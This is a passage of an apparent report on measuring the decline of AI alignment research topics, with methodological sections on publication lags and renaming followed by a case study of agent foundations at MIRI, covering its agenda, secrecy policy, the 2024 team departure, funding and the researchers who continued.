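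A count can rise without opinion of the method recovering, because papers that criticise the method are counted too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from ICML 2026, tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of the true features while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the data. The purpose of the research may also have changed. Only 17 of the 138 studies in the survey have safety or alignment as their main topic, while studies of speech, images and other media rose from one in 2025 to 11 in 2026.

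After the DeepMind team moved away from one method, most of the people who signed its announcement kept working on interpretability. Six of the eight later co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists among the work on using simpler tools for specific safety problems. The page gives an estimate of 30 to 60 people doing such work full-time. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, one of the announcement's two lead authors, also co-wrote the 2026 paper on debate training.

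Many others kept working on the topic after a leading team left, so the field as a whole hadn't abandoned it. But the team's departure is important, and it can't be seen in either the survey's count or the steep rise in interpretability preprints. If the newer authors also lost interest, the count might not reflect that for another year or more.

### Why papers outlast a decision to stop

When a team decides to stop working on a topic, it usually has experiments under way, drafts to finish and papers under review. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks. Two of its authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also signed DeepMind's announcement. The preprint appeared in February, a month before the announcement, but ICML didn't meet until July. In a count of conference papers, the paper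 looks like new work on sparse autoencoders, although people who worked on it had already turned to other things.

To see how long the delay can last, suppose a team starts one project a month, and each takes nine months to become a preprint and another six to appear at a conference. The team starts its last project in March 2025 and finishes every project it began.

| Year | Projects started | Preprints | Conference papers |
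|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2025 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 2026 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither series falls in 2025, although the team stopped starting projects in March. In practice, some teams drop unfinished projects, which makes counts fall sooner, and rejected papers go to another conference, which makes them fall later. Tools can extend a topic's output further. DeepMind had released a large set of trained autoencoders, so other people could keep using them without building their own.

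The same delay applies at the start of a revival. A topic can have no recent papers while several teams are working on it, as probably happened with debate in 2021.

### When the simple inference is right

Researchers do give up on topics, so these alternatives shouldn't be used to explain away every decline. A long fall in several independent sources is good evidence of abandonment if no successor term has appeared and the topic's authors have moved on to other topics.

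Checking several sources helps only if the same error wouldn't affect them all. If counts of conference papers, preprints and forum posts on a topic all fall, but every count depends on the same phrase, one change of name could explain all three declines. A fall in papers is much stronger evidence of abandonment when their authors have also changed jobs, because a new name wouldn't make people leave.

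Several clues can be combined to estimate the probability that a topic has been abandoned. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five topics with a falling count has been abandoned, so the odds are 1 to 4. A search finds no successor term, which would happen for 90% of abandoned topics and 30% of the others, so the odds triple. The topic's main authors have all gone elsewhere, which would happen for 90% of abandoned topics and 20% of the others. This multiplies the odds by 4.5, to 13.5 to 4, or a probability of 77%. The calculation assumes that the two clues are independent within each group. If they tend to occur together, the estimate is too high.

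A long period with almost no citations is stronger evidence of abandonment than a short one. Drawing on his earlier research, van Raan (2015) reports in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* that the longer papers go almost uncited, the less likely they are to be revived, and the effect is large. The length of the period matters less for papers with a few citations each year. Revivals are unusual, and Ke and colleagues estimate that nearly 90% of papers have already passed their peak and had a sharp drop in citations.

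These findings are about papers, so they apply to topics only by analogy. They still suggest that one quiet year isn't enough to draw a conclusion, but that after five, with no citations from active researchers and nobody continuing the work, it is sensible to presume the topic abandoned until someone revives it. Until then, a dormant topic can look identical to an abandoned one, and the only sign of dormancy may be a former researcher's statement that the problem is still worth solving.

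The table lists what an investigator should find if each explanation is correct. The last row covers cases like sparse autoencoders, where the count may not fall at all.

| Explanation | Papers | Citations | Authors' later work | Money | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Fewer present the method as alignment research, but many more use it | Mostly from outside the topic, and may fall once the method is standard | Same method, often in company products | Ordinary company budgets replace grants | Technical reports treat the method as routine |
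| Renaming | The old phrase declines as a new one rises | Papers with the new name cite the old work | Same question under the new name | Same recipients, with new grant titles | Researchers explain or use both names |
| Unpublished work | Fall, while related public work may continue | Continue from outsiders | Few papers, but the same jobs | Salaries or general support continue | Staff pages, job advertisements and occasional posts mention the work |
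| Dormancy | Few or none for a time | Low, but may continue | Other topics, with some people ready to return | Little or none until the revival | Researchers still call the question open |
| Completion | Fall after a decisive result | Steady or rising for that result | Follow-up questions or applications | Ends as planned or moves to applications | Specialists agree that the question has an answer |
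| Abandonment | Fall under every name, after a delay | Fall, unless critics or historians still cite the work | Unrelated topics | Ends without a replacement | Researchers explain why they stopped, or say nothing |
| A leading team stops but others continue | May keep rising, partly through critical papers | May keep rising, with more of them critical | The team changes topic or method | Shifts to other recipients | The team announces its decision |

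## The decline of agent foundations, by every measure

People call agent foundations dead more often than any other alignment topic. Its share of safety papers at conferences has fallen almost to zero, and in 2024 the organisation that named the topic parted with its whole agent foundations team. But the topic is unusually hard to measure, because its researchers seldom wrote for conferences and the organisation kept much of its work private.

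### What the topic studied

In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published an agenda called "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) uses the term "embedded agency" for the problem of describing a reasoner that is part of its environment. Such a reasoner is smaller than the world it thinks about, has to reason about itself, and may have parts that work against each other. The standard mathematical picture describes no real system, because its agent stands outside the environment, like a player looking at a chessboard, and can consider every way the world might be.

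One example is the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI system will build an improved version of itself only if it can prove that the new version will be safe. The new version will act on its own proofs, so the old one has to be sure that whatever the new one proves is true. It can't be sure of this if both use the same formal rules. By Löb's theorem (1955), a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. A system that could prove this for every P could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The AI system could fully trust only a successor with weaker rules than its own, so each generation would be weaker than the last.

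Nate Soares, a senior researcher at MIRI, wrote in the 2018 update that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of a closely related problem, tiling agents. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", because he wasn't putting much time into writing papers. A count of papers can't include such a result until somebody writes it up.

Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, is the topic's best-known result. Soares said he was excited that there was now a theory of how to assign such probabilities sensibly, which nobody could write down a few years earlier, and not by any one algorithm or theorem. MIRI calls this kind of progress "deconfusion". Larks, who wrote the early yearly reviews, described MIRI's work as an outsider in *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), saying that MIRI looked for places where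 current models of agents and decision-making fail and tried to improve them.

### Which later work counts

Whether the topic has declined depends partly on which newer lines of research belong to it. Three are close enough to cause disagreement:

- Learning-theoretic alignment tries to prove what an agent can learn about its world and how well it will then act. Its main product is infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for agents whose hypotheses may not include the truth. MIRI supported this work and considered it relevant to decision theory and embedded agency, so it has the best claim to be agent foundations.
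- Research on natural abstractions asks whether different minds that learn about the same world will arrive at the same concepts. It began outside MIRI. The question is about agents in general, but researchers can also look for such concepts inside trained networks.
- Singular learning theory, the mathematical account of learning that Timaeus uses, mostly concerns how neural networks develop during training. It shares a taste for mathematics with agent foundations, but it isn't independent of any particular kind of AI system. The genealogy of AI safety files it under interpretability.

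If agent foundations is defined narrowly, as the problems in the 2014 agenda, how well the topic is doing depends heavily on one organisation, MIRI. A broad definition that covers all three lines adds many people who never worked there, and the topic then appears to be doing much better.

People who argue about the decline sometimes use different definitions of agent foundations without noticing. In one discussion of whether MIRI was giving up on agent foundations, the person who raised the question later explained that he meant any research into the nature of agency, while some people who replied had been thinking of the original agenda.

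### Six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025

According to Silva, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 and "almost disappeared". Those shares work out to six of 34 papers in 2020 and eight of 1,282 in 2025, so the number of agent foundations papers rose by two even though their share fell by 96%.

Silva found 37 papers on agent foundations in all, which leaves 23 for the four years in between.

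| | 2020 | 2021–24 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations papers | 6 | 23 | 8 |
| Papers per year | 6 | 5.75 | 8 |
| Share of safety papers | 17.6% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.04% |

The ten conferences published about six papers a year on agent foundations throughout the period. The topic's share of safety papers fell sharply because other safety topics grew so much.

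Chance can't explain the fall in share, because the Wilson intervals for 2020 (8% to 34%) and 2025 (0.3% to 1.2%) are far apart. But the 2020 share is very uncertain, because any claim that agent foundations once made up a sixth of safety research would rest on six papers.

The change in the count is even less certain. Of the 14 papers from 2020 and 2025, eight (57%) are from 2025, with a Wilson interval of 33% to 79%. The underlying output in 2025 could therefore have been anywhere from half to nearly four times the 2020 level.

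Since the conferences nearly tripled in size, a topic that kept pace would have gone from six papers to about 17. Agent foundations had fewer than half that many. Even this shortfall could be due to chance, because 74% of the papers the conferences accepted in those two years were from 2025, and 74% is inside the interval.

The starting share also depends on Silva's second reading, which removed a much larger share of the candidates from 2020 than of those from 2025. If it had removed only a fifth in both years, roughly 125 safety papers would have remained for 2020, and the six on agent foundations would have been about 5% of them. Some of the restored papers might also have been on agent foundations, which would put the share above 5%. A fall from 5% to 0.6% is still steep, but much smaller than a fall from 17.6%.

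### Work that conferences seldom publish

The forum post on machine learning research found 27 agent foundations papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2019 and 2026, or 1.2% of safety papers. These conferences probably never published most of the research on this topic.

The year 2020 is a useful check because MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) describes the organization's public research from that year. At least eight of the pieces it highlights are on agent foundations, including Kosoy and Appel's work on infra-Bayesianism, four pieces by Abram Demski, and Scott Garrabrant's framework of Cartesian frames. The usual model of an agent assumes that the agent and its environment affect each other through a fixed channel, whereas in Garrabrant's framework the boundary between them depends on how one chooses to divide up the situation.

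MIRI names an academic venue for only one of the eight, the *Journal of Applied Logics*, which neither conference study covers. Most of the others were posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Silva's six papers from the same year probably came mainly from other people, who may not have thought of their work as agent foundations.

Soares gave a reason for this in 2018, when he complained that AI had no venue where researchers could report being a little less confused about something than before. Such results tend to sound obvious once stated, so they are unlikely to impress reviewers. He also admitted that his papers for academic publication explained the original confusion badly.

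The forum figures fit this account. LessWrong has one post tagged agent foundations for every four tagged interpretability, while the three conferences have one agent foundations paper for every 24 on interpretability. Relative to interpretability, agent foundations is between five and six times as prominent on the forum as at the conferences.

Conference counts still show that most of the recent growth in safety papers came from people outside the established safety community, and that hardly any of them took up agent foundations. Topics such as red-teaming, by contrast, grew because ordinary machine learning researchers could work on them with the skills and equipment they already had.

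### From one forum to another

MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in 2015 for technical discussion of its agenda. The Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018 and took over its old posts. A count of posts on the original site would show the topic ending that year. On the new site, the same researchers posted alongside people working on other alignment topics, so their share of posts would have dropped even if they had written as much as before.

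Four years after the move, the topic was still prominent. Kirchner and colleagues' "alignment foundations" cluster had 988 documents in 2022, the most of their five clusters. But LessWrong's agent foundations tag had only 345 posts by August 2026, about a third as many, despite four more years of posting. The cluster is broader than the tag, since it includes many kinds of conceptual work. The tag also omits many relevant posts, because those on logical induction, infra-Bayesianism and natural abstractions have their own tags and don't always carry the general one.

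A tag's total, such as the 345 posts here, can't show a rise or a fall. A yearly series would need to combine all these tags, count each post once, and report the number of different authors. The author count matters more here than for most topics because a handful of people wrote so much of the foundations cluster.

### MIRI turns to mathematics

So few people worked on agent foundations that its history is largely that of MIRI. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, which aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then decided that such a system wouldn't automatically be good, and from about 2003 the institute worked on how to make one safe. For years it put much of its effort into building a community, training people to reason better, and running an annual conference.

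It changed its name and dropped most of these activities in 2013. In its strategy for that year, MIRI (2013) said that it would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on mathematics. It gave several reasons:

- Universities such as Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do outreach, with prestige that MIRI couldn't match.
- Very few people could do good research on AI strategy, and newcomers found it hard to catch up because nobody had written down most of the existing analysis.
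- The philosophical problems were so confusing that nobody could state them precisely. MIRI hoped to turn them into mathematical ones over time.
- A mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about AI. Within hours of MIRI posting a draft result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and several other mathematicians had commented on it.

MIRI tested the idea cheaply. It planned workshops of four to eight people at about $5,000 each and wasn't sure it would hire any new researchers that year.

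Only the hope that academics would take up the problems can be checked against later counts, and at machine learning conferences it mostly failed. Some mathematicians and philosophers may have published on the problems in journals, which the conference studies leave out. But in 2018 Soares wrote that most people in the field looked at MIRI "kind of funny" when it was excited about logical induction.

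### Private by default

In 2017 MIRI began a second programme alongside agent foundations. MIRI wanted to find new low-level methods of building AI that would be easier to understand and align than neural networks, and to test its ideas by writing software. The work required engineers as well as mathematicians. The 2018 update called the new work "quite contiguous" with agent foundations but treated it as separate, and said embedded agency was still a major focus.

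In the same update, MIRI announced that most of its research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them. One worry was that a better theory of how to aim a powerful system might also help people build one. Soares claimed only that this was hard to predict, not that it was likely in any particular case. Researchers had also noticed that they held back from promising ideas while they worried about the consequences of publishing, and that they thought more freely at private retreats. Soares also believed that half-finished ideas were too little use to outsiders to justify the time spent explaining them.

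MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. It would have more trouble attracting researchers and donors, and would get less feedback from people outside the organization.

This policy makes MIRI's paper count after 2018 very hard to interpret. If a team produces ten results a year and goes from publishing eight to two, its count falls by 75% even though it is doing as much research as before. The published work is also a poor guide to the rest, since MIRI warned in 2020 that its public research was not representative of all its work.

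Secrecy can also cause a real decline later. Students can't build on unpublished results, and a topic with few visible results attracts few students. MIRI accepted this risk because it thought that progress would come from a small group thinking hard, as with Michael Faraday's early work on electromagnetism, and that the group could explain its ideas clearly later. If the group then broke up, fewer people outside it could continue the work.

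### The push that failed and the team that left

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the project begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares wasn't sure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. He thought the project wasn't worth continuing partly because it was moving too slowly for the deadline he believed alignment researchers faced. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to different experiments.

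The announcement was about the other programme, though many readers took it as the end of agent foundations. The agent foundations researchers were still working, and the announcement described Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as the most interesting public research of the year.

MIRI ended its work on the topic three and a half years later. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, because it no longer expected alignment researchers to succeed in time. In its newsletter that summer, MIRI said that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that such work would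 yield significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, before deciding to part ways.

This is clear evidence of lower esteem, but the reason MIRI gave was mainly about time. MIRI didn't say that the problems were unimportant or had been shown to be insoluble. Someone who expects advanced AI to arrive later, or governments to delay it, could agree with MIRI about the pace of the research and still want people to do it.

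One commenter on the announcement made a similar argument. A pause is meant to provide time for something, he wrote, so an organisation that wants one should be glad to sponsor research that would need that time. Someone from MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and was glad that agent foundations existed, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in this particular topic to keep supporting it. They therefore had doubts about the topic itself as well as the deadline.

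### Did MIRI give up?

People were arguing about this well before the team left. In 2023, a LessWrong user remarked that MIRI had at least temporarily given up on carrying out technical research agendas, and staff replied that this was false. They said that remote work and changes of membership had slowed the agent foundations team but never stopped it, and that at least one other team had been working continuously since 2017. They did say that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer saw an agenda promising enough to work on themselves. One staff member objected that MIRI had admitted to having no good plan, and that people were retelling this as if it had a plan and was unwilling to carry it out.

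Both sides were partly right, because they were talking about different people. In 2020 the two leaders would have said they worked on a technical agenda every day, but by 2023 they would have said they no longer did. The team continued for another year. Dating the end of agent foundations at MIRI to the 2020 announcement therefore puts it three and a half years too early.

A researcher whom MIRI had supported later argued that MIRI's loss of hope is weak evidence about how promising the topic is. In this researcher's view, MIRI made important progress but engaged too little with earlier research, was poorly organised and became something of an echo chamber. When it "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. If that is right, MIRI's pessimism helped cause the topic's decline, and a student who avoided agent foundations because MIRI had left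 it was relying on one organisation's experience.

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, thought that the team had been a clear success for its time and that many of its ideas had become foundational to wider discussions of agency in AI. He thought that the programme that failed had been the right bet but had led to essentially nothing. As an employee, he isn't a neutral judge, but citations could test his claim about wider influence. If researchers elsewhere were using the ideas without working on the topic, that would be a case of partial absorption.

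### Money that peaked after the bad news

MIRI's income is the best-documented funding connected with agent foundations, and it did not follow the same trend as the research. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7.7 million in April 2020, its largest grant to the organisation up to then, which covered about 60% of MIRI's expected budget for two years. MIRI reported about $6.4 million in support from all sources for 2020, and expected to spend a little over $7.4 million.

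In 2021, the year after MIRI announced that its main research programme had largely failed, its revenue rose to $25.6 million, partly because Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth several million dollars. Judged by MIRI's revenue, the topic would therefore have peaked that year, when MIRI's leaders were looking for other research to pursue.

None of these sums is specific to agent foundations. Most of the support was for MIRI as a whole, which from 2017 put its largest effort into the other programme. Its costs in 2020 also included moving staff out of the city during the pandemic, and it could have spent the same money on policy a few years later.

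In the genealogy, agent foundations, unlike interpretability, has produced fewer preprints per dollar than the average topic. Missing grants exaggerated interpretability's difference from the average. The gap for agent foundations is probably exaggerated too, because the keyword search leaves out forum posts, private results and many relevant preprints.

The two kinds of error multiply. If only half of the money labelled agent foundations went to agent foundations work, and the search found only a quarter of that work, the true ratio of work to money would be eight times the recorded one. The finding may be correct, but it is weak evidence that funders were too generous to the topic.

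Funding after June 2024 matters more, and the evidence on it is mostly about individuals. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't secured any funding. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the team's departure, and then more of it on grant applications and job hunting. He had decided to stop worrying about money for a while and go back to research.

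His case shows how a topic can lose output even though nobody has abandoned it. A researcher who spends half a year on meetings and applications will publish less over the next year or two. If several people in a small topic do this at once, the topic's paper count will dip just as it would if they had lost interest.

### Who carried on

Agent foundations always included researchers outside MIRI, and their work is easier to see after 2024. ALTER (2024), a nonprofit in Israel, reported in mid-2024 that work on infra-Bayesianism was continuing, with a new post on the interpretation of quantum physics and further work by researchers from the MATS training programme. It was excited about new funding for mathematical AI research from the British agency ARIA, and said it was spinning off the infra-Bayesianism work. Kosoy now leads this research at a group called CORAL, so an analyst who followed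 only ALTER would see its agent foundations work end at about the same time as MIRI's.

Dovetail Research, a small group led by Alex Altair, also never depended on MIRI for jobs. It accounts for five of the eight people in McAleese's 2025 headcount for agent foundations. The total fell from 18 in 2023 entirely because he removed MIRI's ten staff, but MIRI had said that its agent foundations researchers would continue independently. If all ten had done so, the total would still have been 18. Not all of them worked on agent foundations in the first place, so the true number for 2025 is probably between 8 and 18, before adding anyone McAleese missed at universities.

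A commenter on MIRI's announcement said he had been helping the departing team find an organisation to receive grants on its behalf, and expected this to work for most of its members. He had first wanted to talk MIRI out of dropping the team, partly because its research might become very useful if AI systems could soon help with it. After talking to the researchers, he decided they would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work. He also reported that they hadn't agreed on a leader or a common agenda. A second commenter thought this didn't matter much, since individuals with separate ideas could still use the same organisation for administration.

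Meetings became more frequent around the time the best-known team broke up. The first Iliad conference, on the mathematics of alignment, took place in Berkeley in late August 2024, two months after the team left MIRI. Its organisers planned for more than 100 researchers. Carnegie Mellon University hosted a conference specifically on agent foundations in March 2025, and a second Iliad conference followed that August.

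These meetings are good evidence that the community still exists, but they don't show how large agent foundations is in the narrow sense. Iliad's programme also covered singular learning theory and other mathematical approaches, so many attendees wouldn't have called themselves agent foundations researchers. People may also attend out of curiosity while working on something else. The Carnegie Mellon meeting is stronger evidence than Iliad because it was specifically about agent foundations.

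### In which senses has it declined?

The answer differs for each meaning of the word.

| Sense of decline | Verdict | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer conference papers | No, about six a year from 2020 to 2025 | The numbers are tiny, and most of the work appeared elsewhere |
| Fewer forum posts | Not established | The total for the tag has no dates, and related posts have other tags |
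| Smaller share of safety papers | Yes, very steeply | The starting share rests on six papers and a strict filter |
| Fewer people | Probably, in salaried research jobs since 2024 | Several people carried on independently, and new groups have formed |
| Less money | Yes at MIRI, unclear elsewhere | Most of the recorded grants were for general support |
| Lower esteem | Yes among MIRI's leaders | Their main stated reason was lack of time |
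| Abandoned | No | The work might stop later, especially if independent researchers run out of money |

Of all the measures, a decline in esteem is the hardest to show outside MIRI. Researchers in AE Studio's survey rated theory as the least promising group of topics, and embedded agency came 59th out of 76 in the survey of research areas by O'Brien and colleagues. But each survey took place only once, so neither can show a change over time. Most alignment researchers may have once thought highly of agent foundations and changed their minds. It is just as possible that many new people joined the field who never thought highly of it, which lowered the average opinion even though few individuals changed their minds.

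Even if agent foundations is defined narrowly, without natural abstractions and singular learning theory, the evidence is against abandonment. There were people working on infra-Bayesianism in 2024, a small research group in 2025, and enough interest for a conference on the topic that year. Of the six things that can happen to a topic, the closest fit is a move, from one organisation that paid salaries to several small groups and independent researchers. This has made the topic more vulnerable, because a salaried team can survive a few years without results that impress outsiders, as MIRI's did, while researchers on one-year grants have to persuade a funder again each time.
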